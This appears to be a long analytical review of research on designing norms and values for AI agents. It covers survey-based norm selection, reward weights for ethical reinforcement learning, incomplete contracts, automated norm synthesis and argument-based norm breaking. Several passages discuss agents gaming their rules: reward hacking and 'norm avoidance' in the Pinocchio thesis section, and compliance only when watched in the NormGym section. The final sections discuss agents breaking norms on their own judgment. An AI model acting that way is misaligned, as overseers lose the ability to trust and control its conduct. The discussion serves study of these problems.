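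This solves the problem of mediocre norms, but it requires a strict ranking of values. In the Czech case, permissiveness would come first, and religious respondents' objections to adoption would have no effect, however strong they were. The number of norms still matters when values tie. If the country ranked free movement and safety equally, border controls would win by three norms to one, so the result would depend partly on how finely someone had divided the rules.

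### The people a norm burdens

Serramia and colleagues justify relying on a society's preferences by arguing that its norms should follow its own moral values. This argument has some merit, because a legislator who ignores what citizens think must rely on something else, which may just be the legislator's own opinion. But the method can only show what a population's answers imply. If opinion in Albania changed, the recommendation would change with it, and the calculation would not show which of the two laws was better justified.

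The method also gives no extra weight to the people a norm affects most. A ban on adoption by homosexual couples affects couples who want children, and the children they might have adopted, far more than it affects a respondent who merely disapproves of such adoptions. The survey records how strongly people agree or disagree, but not what they could lose. Suppose 3 per cent of the Albanian respondents hoped to adopt as a homosexual couple and all of them gave the most favourable answer. Each of their answers would have to count about 22 times as much as anyone else's for permission to score above zero.

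A method based on outcomes could include these losses if the designer chose a value function that measured them. The fairness formula in the tax society did not measure them, and honest poor people were worse off as a result. Neither method protects a minority by itself, but the survey method gives the designer no way to include the harm, even if they know about it.

Setting ε to 1 removes another possible safeguard by making permission and prohibition exact opposites. In practice, a ban on divorce stops people who need one from getting it, while a law permitting divorce still lets people who disapprove of it stay married. This is a reason to require more support for a ban than for a permission, but the formula does not. The argument is less simple for adoption, because a child's interests are also at stake.

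*VISPA* (2026) warns of a related problem with language models, that aligning a model only to people's average preferences can hide how much those preferences differ. It proposes a way to make the model's answers reflect several values. Although a model can present several views in one answer, a country needs a single law on whether a couple may adopt.

Serramia and colleagues would reply that their method only supports a decision-maker. They presented it in 2018 as a decision support system. In *Value-aligned AI*, the designer is a policy-maker who knows the field, supplies the candidate norms and makes sure each is acceptable on its own. The program then only looks for the best combination. On this view, a policy-maker who considers a ban discriminatory should leave it off the list.

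The reply gives minorities some protection, but it does not fit the survey case well, because both bans were on the list and so already counted as acceptable by this standard. Removing them would not be enough for Albania either. The two permissions have negative scores, so the program would select no norm at all. Divorce and adoption usually require a court or another authority to act, and without a norm allowing it to do so, the couples might be no better off than under a ban. To guarantee the permission, the policy-maker would have to set its xᵢ to 1 in advance and let the program choose the remaining norms. The policy-maker would have to justify this with an argument about rights, since the survey answers count against the permission.

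## Agents that learn norms through rewards

Choosing a norm does not make agents follow it. In the tax society, the agents who pay and those who evade were fixed in advance, and the survey method does not model behaviour at all. Another line of work uses reinforcement learning, placing agents in an environment where they learn that following the norms brings more reward. An agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over many rounds, it learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as much total reward as possible.

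According to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, many researchers either add a reward for ethical behaviour to the agent's other rewards or penalise unethical behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar do both in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). They also set out to prove that the agent will learn to behave ethically, a proof they had not found in earlier work that combines rewards in a weighted sum.

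### Penalties and bonuses

The agent has a reward R₀ for its own goal, such as arriving quickly. A second reward, R_N, is a penalty for breaking a norm and is otherwise 0. A third, R_E, is a bonus for praiseworthy acts and is also otherwise 0. The agent learns from the sum

$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

where w is the ethical weight. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy has a better expected total of penalties and none has a better expected total of bonuses. Among the ethical policies, the designer wants the agent to learn the one that serves its own goal best.

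This definition is demanding because it counts an agent as unethical if it passes up a chance to do something praiseworthy, even if it never breaks a norm. The bonus is meant for acts that go beyond duty, but the method makes the agent perform them no matter how much they interfere with its own goal, so in practice they become duties. A designer who only wants the norms obeyed can leave the bonus out.

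### A weight that is too low and one that suffices

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a version of the litter game in which one agent learns and the other follows a fixed behaviour. The learner gains 20 when it reaches its destination and loses 1 at each of its other steps. It gains 10 for pushing the litter into the bin and loses 10 for throwing it at the other agent. Three policies can be optimal, depending on the weight. The first three columns of numbers give the expected totals for each policy, and the last three give its overall score at different weights.

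| Policy | Own goal | Penalties | Bonuses | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the litter at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | **3.67** | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Clear the way without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | **2.27** | 2.27 |
| Push the litter into the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | **2.29** |

At a weight of 0.1, the agent throws the litter at the other agent. At 0.5, it obeys the norm but ignores the bin. Using the bin is its best choice only when the weight is above 0.7.

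To find the threshold in general, let G be a policy's expected total for the agent's own goal and E its expected total of penalties and bonuses. An unethical policy ρ may offer the agent a personal gain over the best ethical policy π*, but it always has a lower ethical total. The weight has to be large enough that the ethical loss outweighs the gain for every such policy:

$$w > \max_{\rho}\ \frac{G(\rho)-G(\pi^*)}{E(\pi^*)-E(\rho)}$$

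The ratio is 4.08/12.4, or 0.33, for throwing the litter and 1.68/2.4, or 0.7, for clearing the way, so the weight must exceed 0.7. A large enough weight always exists in a finite environment with an ethical policy, because there are finitely many policies to compare that don't choose at random.

Comparing all the policies would still take too long in most environments, so the algorithm computes only those that are optimal for some weight. It picks the one with the highest ethical total, then solves for a weight at which that policy scores higher than the others.

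Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then let an agent learn in the resulting environment with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The agent learned to take the litter to the bin on its way to the destination. In a later run of 5,000 rounds with a weight of 0.71, its totals settled at the calculated values, 0.59 for its own goal and 2.4 for ethics, in fewer than 1,500 rounds. This confirms that the algorithm works as intended on a small grid. It is not much evidence about larger environments, because Q-learning finds an optimal policy on such a grid if it trains long enough, and the designer had already worked out which policy that would be.

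### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that, in any finite environment where at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight at which every optimal policy is ethical and serves the agent's own goal as well as any ethical policy can. It does not cover behaviour during training, when an agent that learns by trial and error will probably throw litter at someone before it learns not to. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* treats the requirement to behave ethically during training as a separate problem.

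The agent must also get close enough to an optimal policy, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) states when it repeats the result. How close depends on the weight. At a weight of 0.71, putting the litter in the bin scores only 0.024 more than just clearing it out of the way, so an agent that comes within about 1 per cent of the best score may still leave the litter lying around. At a weight of 1, the difference is 0.72. The same paper reports that the designers chose weights that interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible. The smallest sufficient weight interferes least, but it also leaves the least room for error.

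To compute the weight, the designer has to know the agent's own reward, how much the agent discounts later rewards, and the environment, including where each action leads. Learning agents usually discount a later reward by multiplying it by a factor γ for each step of delay. The values in the table match γ = 0.7, which is why the bonus of 10 is worth only 2.4 at the start. The threshold for these three policies is 2.1 − 2γ. An agent with γ = 0.9 needs a weight above 0.3, but one with γ = 0.5 needs a weight above 1.1 and would ignore the bin at a weight of 0.71.

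The method doesn't change the agent's learning algorithm, but it assumes considerable control over the rewards the agent learns from. The host of an open system usually doesn't know the agents' rewards or how much they discount future ones, and it doesn't set the reward that another firm's agent learns from. The host can charge fees and pay bonuses, but these work like R_N and R_E only if the agent's developer trains it to take them into account.

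The penalty also has to follow every violation. If it followed only one throw in four, the detection rate in the library example, throwing the litter at a weight of 0.71 would be worth about 2.9 and using the bin still 2.3. The agent would go back to throwing. The weight would have to exceed about 0.83 for the agent to prefer the bin.

The theorem assumes that an ethical policy exists, meaning a single policy that avoids penalties as well as any other and also collects at least as many bonuses as any other. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this assumption to the principle that "ought implies can", but it requires more than the ability to obey the norms. Suppose the bin stands behind a lawn that a norm forbids crossing. No policy then meets both requirements, so the theorem does not apply, but the agent still learns a policy. If crossing the lawn carries a penalty of 1 and using the bin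 earns a bonus of 10, an agent trained with a high weight learns to cross. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define penalties and bonuses separately so that an agent cannot make up for broken norms with good deeds. But the final reward adds them together, so a large enough bonus can outweigh a penalty when the two conflict.

### Where the ethical rewards come from

The theorem also takes the ethical rewards as given. If they are wrong, the method will reliably produce the wrong behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* recommends accepting that constraints and multiple objectives can produce much ethical behaviour, and working instead on how to represent ethics in them. This seems right insofar as the weight is the easier half of the problem, since a designer who has the rewards and a complete model can calculate it.

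The clustering method of *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* also learns the rewards. People compare pairs of courses of action, once for each value and once overall, and the algorithm infers one shared reward for each value. This assumes that people nearly agree on what a value means and differ mainly in how important they find it. The method uses comparisons rather than observed behaviour because rewards learned from behaviour may distinguish the best conduct from the rest without ranking the rest correctly. That ranking matters here because the threshold depends on how much worse each alternative is.

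### Several agents and several values

A later extension of the method covers several agents that learn at the same time. It was tested in a game where two agents gather apples on a small grid. Each needs ten apples to survive, and one is better at gathering than the other. They can put apples into a donation box or take them out. An agent gets an ethical bonus of 0.7 for donating when it has more than ten apples and the box has room. It gets a penalty of 1 for taking from the box when it has ten or more.

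The agents trained for 60,000 episodes and then played 50 test games in each version. When they learned only from their own rewards, the weaker gatherer failed to survive in 60 per cent of the games. With ethical weights between 1.9 and 2.6, depending on the size of the box, both agents survived every game. The better gatherer learned to donate once it had enough for itself, and the weaker one learned to take what it needed.

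With several learners, the proof needs the stronger assumption that each agent has an ethical policy that is best for it whatever the others do. This is plausible for the donation box, because an agent's reward for donating hardly depends on the other agent's choices. The assumption would fail in many other systems. For example, whether a library assistant benefits from reserving books early depends on how many other assistants do so.

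The game also shows how hard it is to write correct ethical rewards. Under its rules, an agent with 11 apples can donate one, take it back and donate it again. Repeating this lowers the agent's ethical total, because the penalty of 1 is larger than the bonus of 0.7. With a bonus of 2, each repetition would add 1 to the total, and if the ethical reward had a high enough weight, the agent would learn to move the same apple back and forth. The extension includes a proof that the relative size of bonuses and penalties does not matter, but the proof assumes that an ethical policy exists. Strictly speaking, none exists in this game, since the policy with the most bonuses breaks the norm. The agents behaved well because the bonus and penalty happened to be in the right proportion.

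In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) mention an extension to several moral values that combines multi-objective reinforcement learning with linear programming, a standard way to optimise under linear constraints. They also object to treating values as static. The weights would need recomputing whenever values changed, and the agents might need retraining. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes explicit trade-offs as an advantage of giving each value its own reward. It also suggests selecting policies that reach a minimum on each value, which does not require deciding how much of one value is worth giving up for another.

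### Good on average, bad in some episodes

A weighted sum of expected rewards can hide how violations are distributed. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies this in Craftax, a survival game far larger than the litter grid. In one test, killing a harmless creature counts as a violation. Agents without ethical training scored 37.1 on average and killed at least one creature in 95 per cent of episodes.

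Singh and colleagues then compared several ways of training agents to kill less. One uses a weighted sum, as in the 2021 method. Another limits the average number of kills. A third applies a limit within each episode, so the agent's score counts for almost nothing after it kills a second creature. The table compares agents with similar scores.

| Training | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill |
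|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% |
| Limit on the average number of kills | 34.3 | 1.3% |
| Limit of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% |

Singh and colleagues argue that an agent that is ethical only on average is not ethical, because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. The argument is convincing for harms of this kind, but the comparison is weaker evidence against the weighted sum than it appears, because the weight was too low, as in the litter game. The penalty for a kill was 10, so at a weight of 0.1 each kill reduced the agent's reward by 1 point. Singh and colleagues put the benefit of a kill at about 2.5 points, so the agent still gained by killing.

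The highest weights brought violations close to zero. They also reduced the score to about 31, roughly 16 per cent below that of the unconstrained agents, but agents trained with a limit of zero kills per episode lost just as much. This makes sense because penalties can never be positive, so an average penalty of zero means that no episode contains a violation. A limit per episode is useful where the designer tolerates some violations or cannot prevent them all. Even then, it permits many violations, since the agents with a limit of one kill made that kill in about half of their episodes.

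Singh and colleagues tried five weights in Craftax, with three training runs of a billion steps for each, and nobody computed a weight that would be sufficient. In a world this large, a designer has to find the weight by experiment, which gives an observed violation rate rather than a proof that the weight is sufficient.

### Putting compliance before reward

The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* compares a learning agent to Pinocchio, who pursues whatever brings a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket to tell him what is right. In the thesis's system, π-NoCCHIO, a group of software advisors plays Jiminy's role. The advisors represent different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. In each situation they exchange arguments about whether a norm applies, and the agent learns from their verdict whether it has committed a violation. The thesis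 tests the system on a simulated taxi, with norms such as a ban on speeding.

Unlike the 2021 method, π-NoCCHIO keeps norms as explicit rules with exceptions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues convert each norm into fixed penalties for particular actions in particular states, so any exception has to be built into the penalties from the start. In π-NoCCHIO, an advisor can argue that a norm does not apply in the current situation, and another can rebut the argument. The thesis also presents ARIA, an algorithm that learns such exceptions from data about behaviour and displays them as a graph of arguments, but it must be given the norms beforehand.

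The other difference is that the agent puts compliance first and considers its task reward only afterwards. The thesis accepts that an agent may balance ethical considerations against performance, but argues that compliance with a norm is an obligation and should not be traded away. This objection has limited force against the 2021 method, because above the threshold its weighted sum leads to the same choices as a strict priority. A strict priority removes the need to calculate the threshold or know how much the agent gains from a violation. However, it requires the designer to control how the agent makes decisions, which the host of an open system usually cannot do.

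Exceptions also give agents a new way to get around norms. The thesis calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend. An agent may, for instance, bring about circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. If a taxi may speed whenever its passenger is ill, a taxi that benefits from driving fast has a reason to seek out ill passengers. It would never violate the norm, so neither a penalty nor a strict priority for compliance would discourage it. The thesis proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance in learning agents. It argues that designers cannot rely on just writing norms more carefully, because conceptual flaws have gone unnoticed many times in the history of computer science.

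## A robot told to carry boxes, and what the rules leave out

Penalties can only enforce the norms a designer remembered to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) with an example already familiar in AI safety. A robot is rewarded for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward depends only on boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. Walking round it would take a few more steps for no extra reward, so a robot that is better at maximising its reward is more likely to break the vase.

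### Why contracts have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the robot's reward to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every circumstance, and economists have long recognised that real contracts never do. The two sides cannot foresee everything. Even when they foresee an unlikely event, working out the best response and agreeing on the wording may cost more than it is worth. Some things, such as how carefully somebody worked, are also hard to prove in court, so a clause about them would achieve little.

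People manage with incomplete contracts because the law and the surrounding culture supply the missing terms. A worker hired to carry boxes would walk round a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention it. If the worker broke it, a court might find that the contract implied a duty to take reasonable care. Colleagues would disapprove, and the employer might look for somebody else. Most workers wouldn't think about these consequences, because they already know that people don't want their vases broken.

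The robot has only the written terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that adding more terms will not be enough, and that researchers should work out how to connect a machine's incomplete instructions to this outside structure, as people do with their contracts.

The comparison is imperfect because courts and colleagues influence a worker partly through the worker's wish to keep the job. A robot has no such concern unless its developer trains it to respond to sanctions. The vase is also an easy case now. A robot controlled by a language model would probably avoid it, since the model was trained on a lot of text about fragile objects. The model is less likely to have learned that this warehouse keeps its left-hand aisle free for the forklift.

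### A million situations

Like a contract, a set of norms leaves some situations uncovered. Suppose the designer describes the room with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a person is in the way and whether the floor is wet. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations. Judging one per second without a break would take about 12 days, and with 30 features it would take about 34 years.

The designer doesn't need a separate norm for each situation, because one norm can cover many. "Stop if a person is in the way" covers 524,288 of them. A feature missing from the list is a bigger problem. If none of the 20 features records whether a vase is present, the room with the vase and the room without it count as the same situation, and the designer could check all 1,048,576 situations without noticing the problem.

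Searching for optimal norms doesn't help here either, because a designer who overlooks vases will leave them out of both the candidate norms and the value functions. Adding norms one at a time as the designer finds gaps is not always safe, since a new norm can lower alignment, as it did in the tax society.

### Two default rules

Every normative system needs a default that either allows or forbids actions no norm mentions. Legal systems often use both, allowing such actions for citizens and forbidding them for officials. Because actions can be forbidden by default, Albanian couples might still be unable to adopt if the survey method selected no norm at all.

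Which default is cheaper depends on how often an unlisted action does harm. Let q be the share of unlisted situations in which going ahead causes a harm H, and let B be the benefit of going ahead in the rest. Allowing the action costs qH on average, and forbidding it costs (1 − q)B in lost benefits. Forbidding is therefore cheaper when

$$q>\frac{B}{B+H}$$

If delivering a box is worth 1 and breaking a vase is worth −50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The designer could also have the robot stop and ask somebody, which we can suppose is worth −0.5 each time.

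| Share of unlisted situations where going ahead does harm | Cost of going ahead | Cost of stopping | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 30 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Asking is the best option over a wide range of q, from 1 to 50 per cent, but nobody can measure q for situations they have not thought of.

A simulated road junction gives a rough idea of how much delay the stricter default can cause. In *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues compared two ways of preventing collisions there, although they did not present them as default rules. The first let cars drive on unless one of four norms told them to stop, for example because a car was approaching from the left. The second used traffic lights that let cars through from one lane at a time while all others waited. Both prevented collisions among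 cars that complied. A trip took 19 steps when unobstructed, 27 under the four norms and 46 with the lights. But the four norms were developed from earlier collisions in the simulation, while the lights worked from the start. Better-designed lights would presumably have caused less delay.

Neither default would have saved the vase if the norms had included a permission such as "the robot may cross the room when nobody is in the way". Permissions can have gaps just as prohibitions can, and a designer who wasn't thinking of vases would have made no exception for them. A default applies only when no norm covers the situation, and this permission already allows the crossing. For the same reason, a robot instructed to ask about unlisted situations would not ask about this one.

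Explicitly permitting something is also different from having no rule about it. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that the freedom to choose one's books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones. A librarian who refuses to lend a book breaks a rule if the library has a rule that readers may borrow anything, but not if it has no rule about what they may borrow.

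### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

Suppose the designer adds the norm "do not touch the vase", and the robot then knocks the vase over by pushing a box into it. In the original failure, no norm protected the vase, but here the robot complies with the wording of a norm meant to protect it. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) warn in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* that a sufficiently intelligent agent can violate the intent of a set of rules without breaking any of them.

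A norm can also defeat its purpose by covering too much. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of AI moderators that apply a rule against slurs to minority users who have reclaimed those words. The rule presumably exists to protect these users, but applying it rigidly silences them.

Counting violations doesn't reveal the problem in any of these cases. The designer needs to write a norm protecting the vase. In the other two cases, somebody has to interpret an existing norm by asking what it is for. A designer could let the agent do this and depart from the wording when necessary, but that brings its own risks.

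### More general norms

An obvious reply is to write broader norms. "Do not damage property" protects vases, laptops and windows, whether the robot would hit them with its arm or with a box. This is an improvement, and probably the first thing a designer should try.

Broader norms also forbid more harmless behaviour, so a short list of norms can be quite restrictive. In a later version of the junction experiment, described in *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues arrived at five norms. A car sees three squares, each of which is empty or holds a car facing one of four ways, so there are 125 possible views. Under the five norms, it must stop in 57 of them. One norm requires a car to stop behind any car heading the same way, which is rarely necessary because the car in front rarely stops.

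A broader standard, such as "take reasonable care", covers nearly everything, but only because it leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Courts and custom define what the phrase means for human workers, and a robot needs some substitute for them.

Al Nahian and colleagues tried using a text classifier for this purpose. Earlier researchers had trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant never does. It classified descriptions of behaviour from the comic with up to 90 per cent accuracy, and those from two other collections of text with 83 and 85 per cent. Al Nahian and colleagues used its output to re-rank the actions of learning agents in three text-based worlds. In one, a superhero must stop a bank robbery, and the shortest way involves beating an informant and shooting the robber. They report that agents trained with the classifier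 behaved more acceptably than agents trained only on the task.

This is some evidence that a machine can apply a vague standard to actions that no rule names. But the classifier was wrong about roughly one description in six outside the comic, and the comic reflects the manners of one society at one time. The classifier also judges only what the description includes. "He carried the box across the room" is unobjectionable, so someone or something must first notice the vase and mention it.

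### Norms written while the system runs

Designers could also start with few norms and add more when something goes wrong. IRON produced the junction norms in this way, starting with none at all. In the run that Morales and colleagues describe, the first collision happens at step 13, and IRON writes a norm to prevent another like it. It announces the norm to the cars, keeps watching and rates each norm by what happens when cars follow or break it:

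$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{s}{s+5c}\qquad\qquad \text{necessity}=\frac{2h}{2h+m}$$

Here s is the number of cars that followed the norm safely in the latest step, and c is the number that followed it and collided. Similarly, h is the number that broke the norm and collided, and m is the number that broke it without colliding. IRON keeps a running average of both ratings. It drops norms that score badly on either, and merges specific norms into a general one once they have all scored well.

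The cars in this run ignored the norms 30 per cent of the time. IRON tried 41 norms and had settled on the final five by step 1,375. It settled in all of 100 runs at violation rates of up to 40 per cent, but could no longer do so at 80 per cent. Morales and colleagues did not count collisions that followed a violation, and cars that ignored the norms kept crashing. The results show that IRON can find suitable rules for a small, well-defined problem, even when many agents disobey.

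IRON updates a norm's necessity rating only when an agent breaks the norm. If every agent complies, the rating stays at its starting value of 0.5, well above the 0.2 at which IRON removes a norm. IRON can therefore identify an unnecessary norm only if agents sometimes break it, and it would never remove a regimented norm, which agents cannot break, for being unnecessary.

Morales and colleagues set out what IRON requires of a setting:

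- It must be able to recognise a conflict.
- The cause must be an action in the previous step, by an agent involved in the conflict.
- Only a few agents can be involved in each conflict.
- The number of possible norms must be small.

The first requirement matters most for the vase. The designer supplies the test for conflicts, which at the junction detects collisions between cars. A test for collisions between robots would not detect a broken vase, so IRON would write no norm about it. The designer would still have left out the vase, but from the definition of a conflict rather than from the norms.

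Morales and colleagues have a partial answer. They also applied IRON to a simulated online community, where a conflict is any content that many users complain about, so the designer doesn't have to predict what people will object to. This gives participants more influence than usual. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* notes that a central mechanism typically writes such norms without consulting them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes another framework, in which agents can request norms. But complaints work only for harms that people notice and can trace. If assistants hoard library reservations in March and queues build up in May, people can't trace the queues to the hoarding.

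Any method that learns norms from conflicts also needs at least one conflict to occur. Simulated crashes harm no one, and most owners could accept one broken vase. But to prevent irreversible harm to people, the designer would have to find the norms in a simulation first, which again covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

Repairing norms exactly is no easier than finding them. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that finding the smallest revision to fit records of good and bad behaviour is NP-complete too. Approximate methods like IRON avoid this difficulty, but someone still has to label the behaviour as good or bad.

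### Institutions that rule on new cases

Human societies use courts and other bodies to decide cases that weren't settled in advance, and people can usually predict those decisions. A 2026 research agenda by Hadfield and colleagues proposes giving AI agents both similar institutions and the ability to predict their decisions. It calls the agents' part normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust.

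In outline, the institutional part would have a community choose a panel by a democratic procedure, much as the law governs how judges and juries are chosen. The panel would publish standards, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. When an agent was unsure, it would send a question to an online service, which would reply with a ruling. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent deals with a supplier who has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants to be paid before delivering anything else. The agent could ask whether the judgment is valid and what the community expects.

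The panel considers only cases that come up, so nobody has to list a million situations, and it can change its rulings when people's values change. The proposal has not been tried, and speed would be a problem. If robots sent 10,000 questions a day and a human jury could answer 50, a model that predicts the jury's verdicts would have to answer the other 9,950. The agenda allows for this and suggests regularly checking the predictions against real verdicts. Even so, most rulings would come from a classifier, though perhaps a much better one than the classifier trained on the comic.

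*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a language model as a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting, where six to ten agents live under a hidden norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary, such as a ban on using a certain door, so that the model cannot already know them. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a visible red cross. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

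| | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure is inflated because it takes the best of about four attempts at each norm. The two GPT-5.6 Sol results are more informative. The model does more than twice as well when it knows the norm, so most of its failures come from not finding out what the norm is. This indirectly supports the institutional proposal, because an agent that could get a correct answer would probably act on it. It is also a good reason to write norms down where possible.

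The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from those of others, and hardly at all from watching agents comply. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol treated moving within six squares of agents from another group as forbidden. It saw 173 such moves go unpunished, but dropped the rule only after it was punished for something else. A person would probably have concluded much earlier that such moves were allowed. A robot that learned this way would have to break the vase itself to learn that it shouldn't, even if it had just watched another robot be punished for breaking one.

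Wynn and colleagues found the opposite mistake, copying too much. In their experiments, a newcomer joined a group of agents that discussed exam questions and ignored anyone who did not follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. The newcomer rarely worked out the norm when it had only a memory of past discussions. It did much better when a second model edited its messages to help it fit in. But if individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, the second model often copied those too.

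Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave some members habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models kept copying and ran out of room for the norm and the answer. Even with the strongest editing model, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. In comparable experiments, by contrast, preschool children copy pointless actions less when doing so has a downside.

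Newer models may well improve on these results, but even a fully competent agent would only be good at predicting sanctions, and it could use that skill to break norms when nobody is watching. The agenda therefore also calls for normative compliance, which means following the community's norms even when punishment is unlikely. Neither experiment can measure this because every violation brings an immediate sanction, so a robot that avoids the vase only when its owner is in the room would get full marks in both.

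## Agents that may break a norm for the sake of a value

An agent that follows its community's norms even when nobody is watching will still do harm if a norm gives the wrong result. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the well-known example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) suppose that somebody has a heart attack in the middle of the park. The rule plainly covers ambulances, so the norms have no gap. But the rule exists to keep people in the park safe, and obeying it could kill one of them. If bollards block the entrance, the ambulance can't get in at all, which is the usual objection to regimented norms. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that agents in open systems should be able to work out when and how to break a norm.

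### Arguments tied to values

One method ties each argument for or against an action to a value that the action promotes or demotes, and each agent ranks the values. An argument defeats a conflicting one unless its own value ranks lower. Two agents with different rankings can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both reason correctly.

Their main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which serves progress and safety. A car approaches a stationary obstruction, such as a parked van, while another car comes the other way. Both can still stop. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 combinations. The most important are these:

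| Our driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Hits the van, losing progress and safety |
| Stops | Stays safe but makes no progress |
| Changes lane, and the other driver stops | Gets past, while the other driver loses progress |
| Changes lane, and the other driver continues or slows down | Head-on collision |
| Mounts the pavement | May hit pedestrians |

In both of the first two rows, drivers comply with the norm but sacrifice something it is meant to protect. A driver who ranks safety first will stop, because the risk of a collision defeats the argument from progress, while one who ranks progress first will pull out and hope that the other driver is less reckless.

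If the opposite lane is empty, safety is no reason to avoid changing lane, so both drivers should break the norm. They should do so by changing lane rather than mounting the pavement, where there might be pedestrians.

The ranking therefore matters only when the values conflict. This suggests a cautious kind of discretion, in which an agent may break a norm only if doing so serves every value involved at least as well as following it would. Such an agent would need accurate facts but no ranking. It could pass a parked van on an empty road, but it probably couldn't drive an ambulance into the park, because even a carefully driven ambulance slightly endangers people on the paths.

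As in the tax society, a strict ranking of values ignores amounts, so a driver who always put safety first would have to stop for a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest calculating expected values in uncertain cases, but then someone has to choose numbers for the agent's values.

Bench-Capon and Modgil propose deriving rankings of values from court decisions and from stories with a moral. Two of their stories support different rankings. In Aesop's fable, the ant refuses to feed the grasshopper, who played all summer, and the grasshopper dies. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, the father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance. On their reading, the ant puts justice first and the father puts mercy first. They accept that several rankings can be morally acceptable and think that some diversity among agents may be welcome. This diversity is a drawback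 for a host that wants to predict the effects of its norms.

### Elessar

A personal agent acts for one user but often affects other people. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that consider the values of everyone involved and may break a norm that conflicts with those values. Its example is an app that shares its user's location. Frank, a student, meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is when he is away from home. Harold has forbidden Frank to share Harold's location publicly.

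For each option a, the agent estimates a score f for each value of each person. The norms and their sanctions influence these scores but have no separate weight. The agent then measures how far the option falls short of the best available score on each value, where w is the value's weight and f⁺ and f⁻ are the best and worst scores among the options:

$$d_{v,a}=w_v\,\frac{f_v^{+}-f_{v,a}}{f_v^{+}-f_v^{-}}\qquad S_a=\sum_v d_{v,a}\qquad R_a=\max_v d_{v,a}$$

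S is the total shortfall and R is the largest single one. The agent rescales both so that they run from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, and combines them:

$$Q_a=k\,S'_a+(1-k)\,R'_a$$

The agent chooses the option with the lowest Q if that option's lead is large enough or if it is also best on S and R. Otherwise, the agent may choose any option that comes close. In the example, Harold gives privacy a weight of 4, Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, and all other weights are 1.

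| Share location with | Frank's shortfall | Harold's shortfall | S | R | Q at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | **0.17** |

The app tells only Grace, which satisfies both norms. However, sharing with everyone has the smallest total shortfall, and the app chooses it if k is above 0.75. If Frank exaggerates by claiming a weight of 5 for pleasure and recognition, the app also shares with everyone at k = 0.5, which breaks Harold's prohibition.

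Ajmeri and colleagues describe R as a measure of fairness to individuals, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst off. But R measures the largest shortfall on any single value rather than the largest total loss to any person. Frank loses 5 in total when only Grace is told, and Harold loses 4 when everyone is told. If R were calculated per person, sharing with everyone would score best for any k. The method protects Harold because his loss falls on one value, while Frank's is spread over three.

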